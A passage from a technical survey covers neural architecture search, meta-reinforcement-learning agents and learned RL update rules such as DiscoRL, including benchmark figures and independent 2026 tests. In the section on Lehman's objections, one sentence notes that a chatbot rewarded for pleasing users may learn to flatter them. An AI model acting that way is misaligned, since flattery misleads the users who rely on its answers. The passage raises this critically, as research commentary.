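The other change lets each position mix in a little information from the positions just before it, ahead of the attention step. The program found by the search also contained useless changes, such as multiplying some values by −1.12, and others that helped only in small networks or did harm. People tested the changes one by one and recommended the two that worked reliably.

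A Primer model with about 500 million weights matched Google's original T5 architecture with 4.2 times less computation, but most of that saving was available without the search. The original needed 15,700 TPU-hours to reach its final perplexity of 13.25. Primer needed 3,800, and a stronger baseline from So and colleagues, which included three known human improvements, needed 4,600. Primer's advantage over this improved human design grew as training continued, and it reached that design's final perplexity of 12.69 in half the time. But when both trained for about equally long, Primer's perplexity was 12.35, less than 3% lower.

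The gain carried over to a larger model with 1.9 billion weights. Given the same computation as an ordinary transformer, Primer did better on 15 of 27 language tasks, worse on 2 and about the same on 10. But in models that fill in gaps in a text instead of continuing it, Primer was only as good as the improved human design. So and colleagues acknowledged that their largest models were far smaller than the leading ones of the time.

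Such checks matter because improvements to the transformer often fail to transfer. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, also from 2021, Narang and colleagues at Google tested many published modifications in one shared codebase on the same tasks. Most made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mostly minor changes or had originally been developed in that codebase. The improvements in So and colleagues' stronger baseline were among the few to pass this test.

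Narang and colleagues' result applies to human designers as much as to search. People also produce many architectures that work only when their inventors test them, and the transformer is the best of a very large number of attempts. Primer transferred better than most, improving training in three codebases without extra tuning, although its inventors ran those tests. Other language models, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron-4, also use its squared ReLU activation.

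### Search in released models

By 2025 companies were using architecture search on LLMs that they released to the public, mainly to make them faster. NVIDIA's Puzzle starts from a finished model. For every layer it trains a set of cheaper replacements to imitate the original layer, and measures how much each replacement disturbs the whole model. It then chooses one option j_ℓ for each layer ℓ by solving

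$$\max_{j_1, \dots, j_L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} q_{\ell, j_\ell} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} c_{\ell, j_\ell} \le C ,$$

where q is the quality of an option, c its cost in time or memory, and C the limit. A model with 80 layers and 50 options for each would have 50^80 possible versions, but Puzzle would need to train only 4,000 separate pieces. The method assumes that the quality of the whole is roughly the sum of the qualities of the parts, so a final round of training repairs the combination. NVIDIA first applied it to Meta's Llama model with 70 billion weights. The resulting model had 51 billion, produced text about 2.2 times as fast and kept 98.4% of the original's accuracy. In 2025 NVIDIA used Puzzle for two larger releases, Llama-Nemotron Super and Ultra.

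Jet-Nemotron, another NVIDIA project from 2025, also begins with a trained model. Full attention compares each word with all the earlier ones, which becomes slow in long texts. The search identifies the few layers where full attention matters most and replaces it elsewhere with a kind that needs less computation. The version with two billion weights matched or beat similar-sized models in accuracy and generated text up to 53.6 times as fast on very long inputs. People designed the new attention block, and the search determined its placement and dimensions.

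Liquid AI, a company that makes models for phones and laptops, tested candidate architectures on those devices during its search. Its LFM2 models, released in 2025, combine many short convolutions with a few attention layers and run up to twice as fast as models of similar size on ordinary processors. For LFM2.5, released in early 2026, the company kept this architecture and improved the models through more training.

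All three projects had a goal that suits search. A computer can measure speed and memory exactly, the best trade-off depends on the particular chip, and trying thousands of combinations by hand would be tedious. The gains are large and commercially useful, but they are gains in efficiency. Puzzle aims to lose as little ability as possible. Jet-Nemotron's accuracy cannot be attributed to the search alone, because the model inherited weights from an earlier one and then received further training.

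Greater efficiency can still lead to greater capability. A company can put what it saves into a larger model or longer training, and a model that writes faster can make more attempts during RL. But a twofold saving helps about as much as doubling the hardware, so it only lets developers take their existing approach further.

### No searched equivalent of the transformer

Published work up to 2026 shows that search can reliably tune a known design, especially for speed on a particular machine. No published search has produced a change as large as the transformer. The leading companies keep most details of their architectures secret, so an unpublished exception is possible.

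The search spaces explain much of this. When Zoph and Le searched for a language model in 2016, their space contained about 6 × 10^16 recurrent cells. All of them read text one step at a time, so no amount of computation could have found a transformer there. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer a year later by removing recurrence. In 2018, DARTS was still searching for better recurrent cells.

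Primer's search space did include the transformer, but the search started from it. In a trial of ten hours on ten chips, So and colleagues found that evolution from random programs made no progress. That trial was tiny by the field's standards, and a much larger search might do better. But a half-built attention mechanism is of little use, so evolution has no reward for the intermediate steps.

Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) note in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* that experts must still design search spaces by hand and rebuild them for each new task. Their system, AgentNAS, and the earlier ASI-ARCH are attempts to have LLMs do this work instead.

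Clune's prediction has therefore come true for parts of an architecture but not for its basic design. The evidence also suggests that architecture still matters in large networks. The human improvements in So and colleagues' baseline cut the computation needed for a given quality by a factor of more than three, and the search then cut it by a further factor of up to two. Savings of that size are worth a great deal when a training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

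## Do agents that learn within their own memory cope with unfamiliar tasks?

Researchers have used meta-learning to train agents that adapt through their memory while their weights stay fixed. These agents cope well with new tasks that resemble their training tasks. There is less evidence that they cope with more distant tasks, partly because researchers seldom test agents on such tasks.

### Learning a good starting point

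The main alternative to learning in memory is to keep ordinary weight updates but begin from better weights. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, MAML. In the nested problem the starting weights θ_0 were random, but MAML learns them. For each task T, the agent plays some episodes with θ_0 and takes one policy-gradient step:

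$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \alpha \nabla J_T(\theta_0).$$

It then plays fresh episodes with the new weights. The outer loop moves the starting weights in the direction that raises the return after that step,

$$\theta_0 \leftarrow \theta_0 + \beta\, \nabla_{\theta_0} \sum_{T} J_T(\theta_T),$$

where β is the outer learning rate. Because θ_T depends on θ_0 through a gradient, this meta-gradient involves the gradient of a gradient. Leaving out the second derivatives made the computation about a third faster and barely changed the accuracy in a test on image recognition.

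In another test, each task was a sine wave with its own height and phase, and the network had to reproduce the curve from a few points. After MAML training, it could infer one half of the curve from points in the other half, which suggests that good starting weights contain information about the shape the waves share. A network trained on all the waves in the ordinary way could not do this, because the same input had different correct outputs in different waves.

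Finn and colleagues also trained a simulated cheetah and a four-legged robot to run forwards or backwards, or at a given speed. MAML adapted to a new direction or speed in one gradient step, while ordinary pretraining sometimes did worse than starting from random weights. But the test speeds came from the same range as the training speeds. The agent also had to complete 20 or 40 episodes before its weights changed, which is slow if it has to react to a surprise.

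### Turning memory into a learner

A network with memory can adapt after every action. Hoppmann and Scholz trace this family of deep meta-RL methods to RL², which Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) introduced in *RL²*. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program draws a task and clears the memory of a recurrent network.
2. At each moment the network receives what the agent observes, its last action and the resulting reward, and chooses the next action.
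3. When an episode ends, the environment starts again but the memory carries over.
4. After a set number of episodes, an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward from all of them.

Because the total counts, an early episode that earns little can still be worthwhile if it reveals how to do better later.

Duan and colleagues tested this on a classic problem in which an agent chooses between levers that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. They compared RL² with the Gittins index, a strategy that is provably the best for a closely related version of the problem. With 5 levers and 10 pulls, RL² earned 6.7 on average and the Gittins index 6.6. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, RL² earned less, 438.9 against 463.7. The same network matched the Gittins index when it was trained to imitate that strategy, so it could represent a better strategy than the one the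 outer RL algorithm had found.

*Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) presented much the same method that month. In one experiment, an agent learned to give up some reward for information. It had eleven levers. One gave a reward of 5 and nine gave 1. The eleventh never gave more than 1, but the exact amount revealed which lever gave 5. The agent pulled the eleventh lever once and the best one from then on. In another experiment, an agent chose repeatedly between two pictures, only one of which brought a reward. After a single choice, it could pick the right one, even with pictures it had never seen in training. But even with the best settings, only 43% of training runs reached this level.

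### Why the memory fits its training tasks

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why this training works. The agent isn't told which task it faces, so it has to behave the same way in any two tasks that could have produced the same history of actions and outcomes. To get the most reward on average, it should weight each task by its probability given that history, then choose the action with the highest expected reward over its remaining time, allowing for what it will learn along the way. This is called Bayes-optimal behaviour. The agent need not calculate the probabilities explicitly, because training on randomly drawn tasks favours network weights that make it act as if it did. The argument assumes that the network can represent the best strategy and that the outer loop finds it.

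Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, checked this on ten prediction tasks and four two-lever tasks for which they could calculate the optimum. The trained agents behaved almost exactly like the optimal ones, and their memories held equivalent information, such as a running record of each lever's rewards. But these tasks lasted only 20 steps, and the results with 50 levers suggest that training can leave agents well short of the optimum on bigger problems.

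Bayes-optimal behaviour is optimal only for the training distribution p(T). Suppose one of two levers pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and which is which is random. An agent has 10 pulls. A simple rule is to stay after a win and switch after a loss. Whichever lever the agent has just pulled, this rule puts it on the better one next time with probability 0.9. Every pull after the first therefore earns 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 on average, and the total is

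$$0.5 + 9 \times 0.82 = 7.88.$$

An agent following the Bayes-optimal rule counts every win so far as a vote for the lever it pulled and every loss as a vote for the other lever, then pulls the lever with more votes. It earns about 8.38.

Now change the chances to 0.3 and 0.1. Even the better lever usually loses, so both rules keep abandoning it.

| Strategy | Total for 10 pulls (0.9 and 0.1) | Long-run average per pull (0.3 and 0.1) |
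|---|---|---|
| Guess every time | 5 | 0.2 |
| Stay after a win, switch after a loss | 7.88 | 0.2125 |
| Follow the majority of votes | 8.38 | 0.233 |
| Know the better lever | 9 | 0.3 |

The rules still beat guessing, but only slightly. An agent trained on the new chances would have learned that a loss is weak evidence, and with enough pulls it would earn close to 0.3.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. Agents trained on pairs of levers whose chances of reward add up to 1 did worse on levers with unrelated chances than agents trained on those levers. But training with chances of 0.75 and 0.25 prepared an agent for 0.6 and 0.4 about as well as training on 0.6 and 0.4. Counting votes is the best strategy for both pairs, as it is for any pair that adds up to 1.

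### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

Bauer, Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind applied the method on a far larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). They trained an agent called AdA in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world. Each task combines a landscape, coloured objects, a goal and some rules, and over 10^40 tasks are possible. A rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they come close together. When rules are hidden, the agent has to experiment, and some experiments use up an object that it needs.

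AdA saw this world through a first-person camera and received reward only when it met the goal. It had several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The objects returned to their starting places between attempts, but AdA kept its memory.

AdA's ability to adapt depended heavily on its memory. It used a transformer that could draw on about 1,800 past steps. A plain recurrent network of the same total size failed to adapt, though adding attention to it closed most of the gap. Meta-learning therefore worked here only after people had chosen a suitable architecture.

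The choice of tasks mattered too, because most random tasks were too easy or too hard to teach AdA anything. The team kept an archive of tasks on which AdA seemed to fall furthest short of the reward it could have earned. A new random task entered the archive if its estimated shortfall was larger than the smallest one there. Agents trained this way did much better than agents trained on randomly selected tasks. The tasks also became more complex as AdA improved, although nobody had planned the sequence. For this reason the paper describes AdA as combining two of Clune's three pillars, though people still designed the world and the language its rules are written in.

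AdA did better with more attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the training distribution. On another 30 tasks, written by hand, AdA and human players both improved over successive attempts, at about the same rate. The human players reported a delay in the controls, which may have lowered their scores.

People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not. In one, the player had to use one object as a tool to move another, which is almost never needed in XLand. A demonstration could in principle show AdA how to solve such a task. AdA did benefit from watching a skilled agent make the first attempt, although it had never trained with demonstrations. Early trials with human demonstrations succeeded on some tasks, but could not overcome the limits of what AdA had trained on.

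Larger networks and longer memories helped, especially when AdA had several attempts. More varied training also helped. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents trained on a pool of 200 million, and the larger network gained more. Bauer and colleagues take this as a sign that large networks can overfit even to 200 million tasks. When trained from scratch, the largest network did worse than one less than a tenth of its size, but it overtook the smaller network after first learning to imitate it.

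How long AdA could keep learning also depended on its training. Agents trained with up to six attempts per task stopped improving after about 13 attempts. Agents trained with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory kept improving for over half an hour.

### Training language models over several attempts

Unlike AdA, which was trained from scratch, an LLM starts with broad knowledge and some ability to learn in context. To test whether explicit meta-RL improves on that, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, used a method called LaMer to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model with four billion weights.

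The model has up to three attempts at a task. After a failure it writes a note on what went wrong and how to do better, and it sees this note and the record of earlier attempts when it tries again. An action in attempt n receives credit for the rewards that follow it in the same attempt, g^(n), and for the rewards of later attempts:

$$G^{(n)} = g^{(n)} + \sum_{m > n} \gamma^{\,m-n}\, g^{(m)}, \qquad \gamma = 0.6 .$$

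A failed attempt that leads to success on the next attempt receives 60% of the credit for that success, whereas ordinary RL would give it none. The notes also receive credit from the next attempt, so the model learns to write useful ones.

The tests included Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets), MineSweeper, and WebShop (a simulated shop where the agent has to find a product that fits a description). The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the strongest ordinary RL method overall.

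| Tasks solved (%) | Sokoban | MineSweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL, with notes, 3 attempts | 12.1 | 9.8 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary RL, 1 attempt | 41.6 | 52.0 | 73.4 |
| LaMer, 1 attempt | 42.4 | 44.1 | 67.8 |
| Ordinary RL, 3 attempts | 44.1 | 55.1 | 75.2 |
| Ordinary RL with memory, 3 attempts | 47.9 | 60.4 | 74.0 |
| LaMer, 3 attempts | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

LaMer did worse than ordinary RL on the first attempt in two of the three environments, but learned much more from that attempt. In the fairest comparison, with an RL-trained model that is also given its notes and earlier attempts, LaMer leads by 8 to 15 percentage points. Both methods used the same number of attempts per weight update, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because its attempts must run one after another.

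Jiang and colleagues then made the puzzles harder by adding boxes or mines, and both models did worse. LaMer stayed ahead by about 10 points on the hardest Sokoban boards, but its lead on MineSweeper shrank from 19 points to about 5. They also trained the models in ALFWorld, a text simulation of housework, on tasks such as cleaning and heating objects, then tested them on two kinds of task they had not practised. LaMer solved 81.0% of the tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary RL, and 50.2% of those that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. These gains are large, but cooling an object is similar to heating one, which the models had practised.

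Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, changed what the training rewards. If R_n is the result of attempt n and R_0 is zero, MAGE rewards each attempt for its improvement on the one before. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the result of the last attempt:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} (R_n - R_{n-1}) = R_N .$$

The model can therefore use its early attempts purely to gather information. MAGE also trains the model against various opponents in tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker without identifying the opponent, so the model has to infer its opponent's habits from earlier games.

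By the final attempt, MAGE succeeded in 67.2% of tic-tac-toe games against a search program, compared with 60.2% for LaMer and 41.4% for ordinary RL. It also solved every WebShop task, but tied with ordinary RL at poker. LaMer's results were less favourable in these experiments than in its original paper, and it did worse than ordinary RL on both Sokoban and WebShop. Both teams used Qwen3-4B, but the MAGE team let it reason at length before acting, while the LaMer team did not in its main experiments. The benefit of training over several attempts may therefore depend on such details.

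MAGE coped with moderate changes. After training on Sokoban boards with two boxes, it solved 91.4% of boards with one box and 46.1% of those with three. On an altered version of WebShop it succeeded 96.1% of the time, compared with 68.8% for ordinary RL. Against a stronger tic-tac-toe program, its share of draws rose from 81.2% to 100% over successive games, and a draw is about the best possible result against near-perfect play. A model trained against a single opponent did slightly better against that opponent but took longer to adapt to the stronger one.

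### The no-free-lunch objection

There is a mathematical reason to doubt that any of these methods could find a learner that is good at everything. Suppose a table fixes in advance what each of two levers will pay on each of 10 pulls, with every entry either 0 or 1. If all 2^20 possible tables are equally likely, past payments give no clue to the next one, and every strategy earns exactly 5 on average. A strategy that earns more than 5 on some tables must therefore earn less on others. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready proved general results of this kind, known as the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learner is better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible tasks.

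The usual reply is that real tasks are not a random sample of all possible ones. In most possible tasks the rewards look like noise, whereas a real lever that paid well this morning will probably pay well this afternoon. Ortega and colleagues give the example of continuing the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. Almost everyone would say 5, although the formula t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 also fits and gives 29. Experience makes 5 more plausible, and a meta-learner can acquire similar expectations from its training tasks. The theorems therefore do not rule out general intelligence if it means competence at most of what people do, because those tasks have much in common.

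The objection still has force against any claim that a learner is general regardless of what it trained on. For prediction, Ortega and colleagues' analysis puts a number on this. An ideal predictor considers every task in p(T), so the probability it gives to the data x is at least p(T\*) p(x | T\*), where T\* is the true task. Taking logarithms gives

$$\text{extra error from not knowing the task} \;\le\; \log_2 \frac{1}{p(T^*)} \ \text{bits}.$$

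If the true task makes up a thousandth of the distribution, the predictor loses at most about 10 bits in total, however long it continues. An ideal learner therefore loses little on rare tasks. But if the distribution leaves the task out, the loss has no limit.

Real agents fall short of this ideal. AdA failed at tasks that required tools even though XLand contains such tasks, perhaps because it encountered them too rarely to learn them. An agent also has to act to get evidence, so if it never tries using one object to move another, it won't learn that this works.

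Much therefore depends on who chooses the training tasks. DeepMind's researchers wrote the rules of XLand, and the LaMer and MAGE teams each picked a handful of games and simulations. Even if an algorithm generated the tasks, as Clune proposes, somebody would still have to decide what it can generate.

How far an agent can go beyond its training tasks is harder to establish. LaMer and MAGE tested their models only on new versions of the training environments. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are stronger evidence of broad adaptation, but OpenAI has not published the model's training tasks, so outsiders cannot tell how unfamiliar the games were. There is also no agreed way to measure how different two tasks are. Changing the reward probabilities of two options from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.1 ruins a good strategy, while an agent that has learned to choose between two pictures can do so with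 any new pair.

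## Can a learned update rule replace hand-made ones?

Unlike an agent that adapts through its memory, a learned update rule can train other networks, so it could in principle replace hand-made rules such as the policy-gradient step and Q-learning. In 2025 a learned rule called DiscoRL outscored every published hand-made rule on a standard set of Atari games. Researchers who have since tried it in other settings report mixed results.

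### A meta-gradient worked out

The simplest thing to learn about an update rule is a single number, such as the learning rate α. Suppose a network has one weight θ and its error is ½(θ − 3)², so that 3 is the perfect value. The slope of the error is θ − 3. Starting from θ = 0 with α = 0.1, one step downhill gives

$$\theta' = 0 - 0.1 \times (0 - 3) = 0.3, \qquad L(\theta') = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 - 3)^2 = 3.645 .$$

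By the chain rule, the meta-gradient, or slope of this final error with respect to α, is the effect of the new weight on the error times the effect of α on the new weight:

$$\frac{dL(\theta')}{d\alpha} = (\theta' - 3) \times \frac{d\theta'}{d\alpha} = -2.7 \times 3 = -8.1 .$$

The negative sign means that a larger α would have reduced the error more. A meta-step of size 0.05 raises α to 0.1 + 0.05 × 8.1 = 0.505. From the same starting point, one ordinary step now reaches 1.515, and the error is about 1.10 instead of 3.645.

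The same calculation works when α is replaced by all the weights of a network that computes the update. It also works over several learning steps, but then it can become unstable. With α = 2.5, each step in the example overshoots and lands 1.5 times as far from 3 as before. The meta-gradient is 13.5 after one step and more than a billion after 20. An outer loop therefore usually computes the meta-gradient over a limited number of updates, which biases it. If a change to the rule makes an agent explore more but the benefit comes only after those updates, the meta-gradient doesn't include that benefit.

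### Earlier learned rules

In 2018 Zhongwen Xu and colleagues used meta-gradients to tune settings such as the discount factor while an agent learned a single task. Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the 2020 rule from Oh and colleagues, went much further. It replaced the return in the policy-gradient step with a number it computed itself. Its agents output a policy and 30 extra numbers with no preassigned meaning, and LPG also computed the targets for those numbers.

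The training environments were small grid worlds and simple chains of states with delayed rewards. LPG beat A2C, a standard hand-made rule, on most of them. During training, the 30 outputs came to encode the reward the agent could expect later. RL researchers call this a value function, and until then they had always supplied it by hand. A version that used a conventional value function instead of the 30 outputs, and learned only how to update the policy, did much worse. LPG could also train agents to play Atari games, which are very different from grid worlds, and did well on some of them.

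Other researchers looked for rules that people could read. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) evolved loss functions out of elementary operations. A loss function is the formula for the error that training reduces. Q-learning tends to overestimate returns, and one of the best evolved functions adds a small penalty on high predictions to the usual Q-learning error. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) had a network learn how strongly to discourage large changes to the policy, then wrote a short formula that captured the main features of the learned function.

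### How DiscoRL works

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) developed DiscoRL at DeepMind and published it in *Nature*. A DiscoRL agent has five outputs:

- the policy π;
- a vector *y* of 600 numbers about the current state, with no preset meaning;
- a vector *z* of 600 numbers for each possible action, also with no preset meaning;
- an ordinary prediction *q* of the return that will follow each action;
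- a prediction *p* of what the policy will be one step after each action.

The update rule is a second network, the meta-network, with about 754,000 weights η. Its input is a stretch of the agent's experience, including the rewards, the ends of episodes and the agent's own outputs. It processes this experience backwards in time, so the target for one moment can depend on what happened later. A slower memory runs through the agent's whole lifetime and adjusts the result. For each moment the meta-network produces targets for the policy and the two unnamed vectors, written π̂, ŷ and ẑ. The agent then reduces the loss

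$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[ D(\hat\pi, \pi_\theta(s)) + D(\hat y, y_\theta(s)) + D(\hat z, z_\theta(s,u)) \big] + L_{aux} ,$$

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of difference that is zero when an output matches its target. L_aux trains *q* and *p* towards targets that people defined.

Suppose the car in the racing game braked before a corner and went on to finish. A good meta-network would output a policy target that makes braking there more probable. The right targets for *y* and *z* are less obvious. At first the meta-network has random weights, so its targets mean nothing. The outer loop optimizes only for how well the agents end up playing, so a number in *y* comes to mean something only if it helps the meta-network set better policy targets. For example, a number that rises before a skid could do this.

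The search for a good meta-network repeats these steps:

1. Many agents play at once, each in its own environment.
2. All of them update their weights with targets from the same meta-network.
3. The program estimates how well each updated agent plays and differentiates back through its last 20 updates.
4. It averages the resulting meta-gradients over the agents and adjusts the meta-network.
5. From time to time it replaces an agent with a new one that has random weights.

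If θ_k are an agent's weights at the start of the 20 updates, the meta-gradient is

$$\nabla_\eta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ \left(\frac{\partial \theta_{k+20}}{\partial \eta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta J(\theta_{k+20}) \right].$$

This works like the worked example, except that the return replaces the error and a whole network replaces α. The resets in step 5 matter because a rule has to work at every stage of training. Without them, the population would soon contain only experienced agents, and the outer loop would stop improving the rule for agents early in training. *GREMLIN* gives the agents' lifetimes as 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps.

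### Results on familiar and unfamiliar games

DeepMind first ran the search on 57 Atari games and called the resulting rule Disco57. New agents trained with it reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on the same games. This is the average of the middle half of the scores, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference player. It beat the score of every published rule, including that of DeepMind's MuZero. Points in many Atari games can accumulate almost without limit, so the result doesn't mean that the agents were 14 times as skilled as people.

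The rule had been tuned on those 57 games, so results elsewhere are better evidence of whether it is general. On ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, Disco57 beat the published methods without any further meta-training. It was competitive on Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. On NetHack, a very long and difficult dungeon game, its score would have placed third in a 2021 competition with more than 40 teams. Unlike the leading entries, the Disco57 agent did not use knowledge of the game to define subtasks or extra rewards.

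Oh and colleagues then added ProcGen and the 30 three-dimensional tasks of DMLab-30 to the Atari games, for a total of 103 training environments. The new rule, Disco103, matched Disco57 on Atari and did better on Crafter, NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, none of which were used to discover either rule. The team also found that the rules could train agents with many more weights, on much more data, than the agents used to discover them.

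Two ablations, in which the team left out or replaced part of the method, qualify this success. A rule discovered on 57 grid-world tasks like those used for LPG did much worse on Atari, as did a rule discovered without *q*, the value function that people had defined by hand. LPG had found its own version of a value function in 2020, and DiscoRL's unnamed outputs could in principle have done the same, but at this scale the search still worked better with a predefined one. According to Oh and colleagues, *y* and *z* added other information, about upcoming large rewards and about how undecided the policy would soon be.

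The search found the best version of Disco57 after about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion in all. Testing one hand-made rule three times on every game takes the same amount of experience, at the usual 200 million steps each time. Researchers normally run far more tests than that to develop a new rule, so the search needed comparatively little experience. But this count excludes the experiments that went into designing the meta-network and the search itself, and differentiating through 20 updates takes much more computation than making them. The search for Disco103 used 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours.

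### Lehman's objections

Joel Lehman, a machine-learning researcher who has worked with Clune on open-ended search, wrote a commentary on DiscoRL for *Nature*. He considered DiscoRL an impressive advance and thought AI would probably play a growing part in designing AI algorithms, but he doubted that this method could remove people from the process.

His main point was that people still define the search space. In his view, DeepMind's most important idea was a new way for a network to express the core of an RL algorithm. The space of possible rules had to be wide enough to contain something new, but smooth enough for the search to make progress. A radically different idea of RL would lie outside that space, and somebody would need a new insight to widen it. In DiscoRL, for example, the meta-network can set any targets for *y* and *z*, but it cannot give the agent a new kind of output or stop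 using the KL divergence.

Lehman also noted that some of the hardest problems in RL have nothing to do with the update rule. One is writing a reward for a complicated real task. If people reward a chatbot for pleasing its users, it may learn to flatter them, and a better update rule would only help it learn this faster.

Third, Lehman doubted that the meta-gradient would lead to unlimited invention, because it changes the rule through a long series of small steps, each of which has to help. Evolution also proceeds by small changes, but it keeps many different lineages alive, while DiscoRL improves a single rule. He suggested that evolutionary algorithms might do better if they needed less computation, or that LLMs could explore possible algorithms more as a research community does. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) and *RLDISCOVER*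 (2026) have since tried using LLMs this way. Goldie and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that researchers had rarely compared ways of meta-learning an RL algorithm, so there was little evidence on which was best.

The effect of scale is the best evidence against Lehman's pessimism. The rule improved when the training environments changed from grid worlds to Atari, and again when their number rose from 57 to 103. If the trend continues, researchers could get better rules by supplying more environments and computation, without a new idea each time. The unnamed predictions also show that many small steps can lead to something that nobody specified.

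But three sets of environments are too few to show where the trend is heading. All three rules also came from the same search space, so the comparison cannot show whether a better kind of rule lies outside it. The value-function ablation supports Lehman, because removing one human idea made the results worse and the search could not make up for the loss. The evidence so far suggests that greater scale can produce very good rules within a well-designed space. It is still unknown whether scale can also reduce the need for people to design the space.

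### Independent tests in 2026

DeepMind released the code and weights of Disco103, so others could test the rule. The independent researcher Octave Gaspard used Disco103 for comparison in *GREMLIN*, which repeated the discovery procedure on a small budget. Gaspard replaced the human-designed games with 16 environments whose rules and rewards came from random neural networks. The table gives the average scores of new agents after four million steps on six human-designed tasks. In the "Untrained rule" column, the meta-network still has its random starting weights. DQN is a well-known form of Q-learning from 2015.

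| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN on only two of the six tasks, and on Seaquest the scores of individual agents varied by more than the difference between the two methods' averages. Gaspard's agents had small networks, and in the four Atari games they received the 128 bytes of the console's memory instead of a picture. DeepMind's results came from large image-processing networks and runs of 200 million steps, so Gaspard's results don't contradict them. But they show that Disco103 isn't automatically the better choice for a small agent with limited experience.

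GREMLIN's rule did better than the untrained one on all 26 games in the study, including the six designed by humans, so training on even random environments can improve a rule. But it scored below DQN on all of those six. The search for it used about 1/150 as much experience as the search for Disco57, so it is hard to tell whether the random environments or the limited experience held it back.

Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, investigated what the slow memory in Disco103 does. One test used Catch, a simple game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball. Multiplying every reward by the same number does not change the best way to play, but it can disrupt an update rule. With its memory working, Disco103 learned to play well when rewards were anywhere from a thousandth to a thousand times their normal size. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update,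 the rule no longer worked well with the smaller rewards. A2C failed at a thousand times the normal size unless it had an extra hand-made procedure for rescaling its predictions, and that procedure did not help with very small rewards. So the learned rule had acquired an ability that designers usually have to add. In a simplified version of Breakout, though, resetting the memory made no such difference.

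In another of Luo's tests, Disco103's apparent advantage over DQN came from how much old experience each method kept, not from the update rule. Luo reversed the controls in Catch halfway through training, and Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN. But DQN was learning from a store of 100,000 past moves, most of which now showed the wrong effects. When Luo cut the store to the same size as Disco103's, DQN did slightly better than Disco103, and when he emptied it at the moment of the change, DQN's lead grew.

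All 30 of Luo's runs on the Atari game Pong also failed, although Pong was one of the games DeepMind had used to develop the rule. In a check after a million steps, the first layer of the agent's network had stopped responding to the test images. This suggests a problem with the network or its settings more than with the rule, but it also means that people still have to get those right. In a larger version of Catch, for example, the choice of learning rate was a tradeoff between faster learning and a slightly better final score.

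DeepMind developed Disco103 for agents that learn alone. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tests it on agents that have to cooperate while their partners are also learning, and compares it with MAPPO, a hand-made method for teams. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen, MAPPO agents scored 18.5 with the partners they had trained with but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103 agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners and got in each other's way less than half as often. In a navigation task, teams trained briefly with Disco103 improved a great deal, but the partner had done most of the improving. When Luo and Li put the trained agent back with its original, untrained partner, the pair did worse than before training. After eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, both with the original team and with new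 partners.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a new rule for games in which the players' interests partly conflict. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. Two agents that follow simple gradient steps often end up betraying each other every time. A meta-gradient would have to pass through the opponent's learning as well as the agent's own, which makes it even more likely to explode. The team avoided this by treating the rule's output as an action. They added random noise to each update, ran four lifetimes from the same starting point, and reinforced the updates that led to better results than in the other three. The resulting rule learned only from its own agent's experience, yet it had the highest average score in a tournament of five games,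 even against methods that could observe the opponent's policy. Four of the five games were very simple, with two choices per round, so the result is little evidence of how the rule would perform on larger problems.

### Learned rules for language models

The most important use of RL today is training LLMs, where the update rules are still largely hand-made. No published experiment appears to have trained an LLM with Disco103. In *I ported Google DeepMind's state of the art reinforcement learning rule*, a programmer announced a version for PyTorch, the software used for most LLM training, and hoped to try it on LLMs. The documentation for this version, *disco-torch*, reports a successful test only on Catch.

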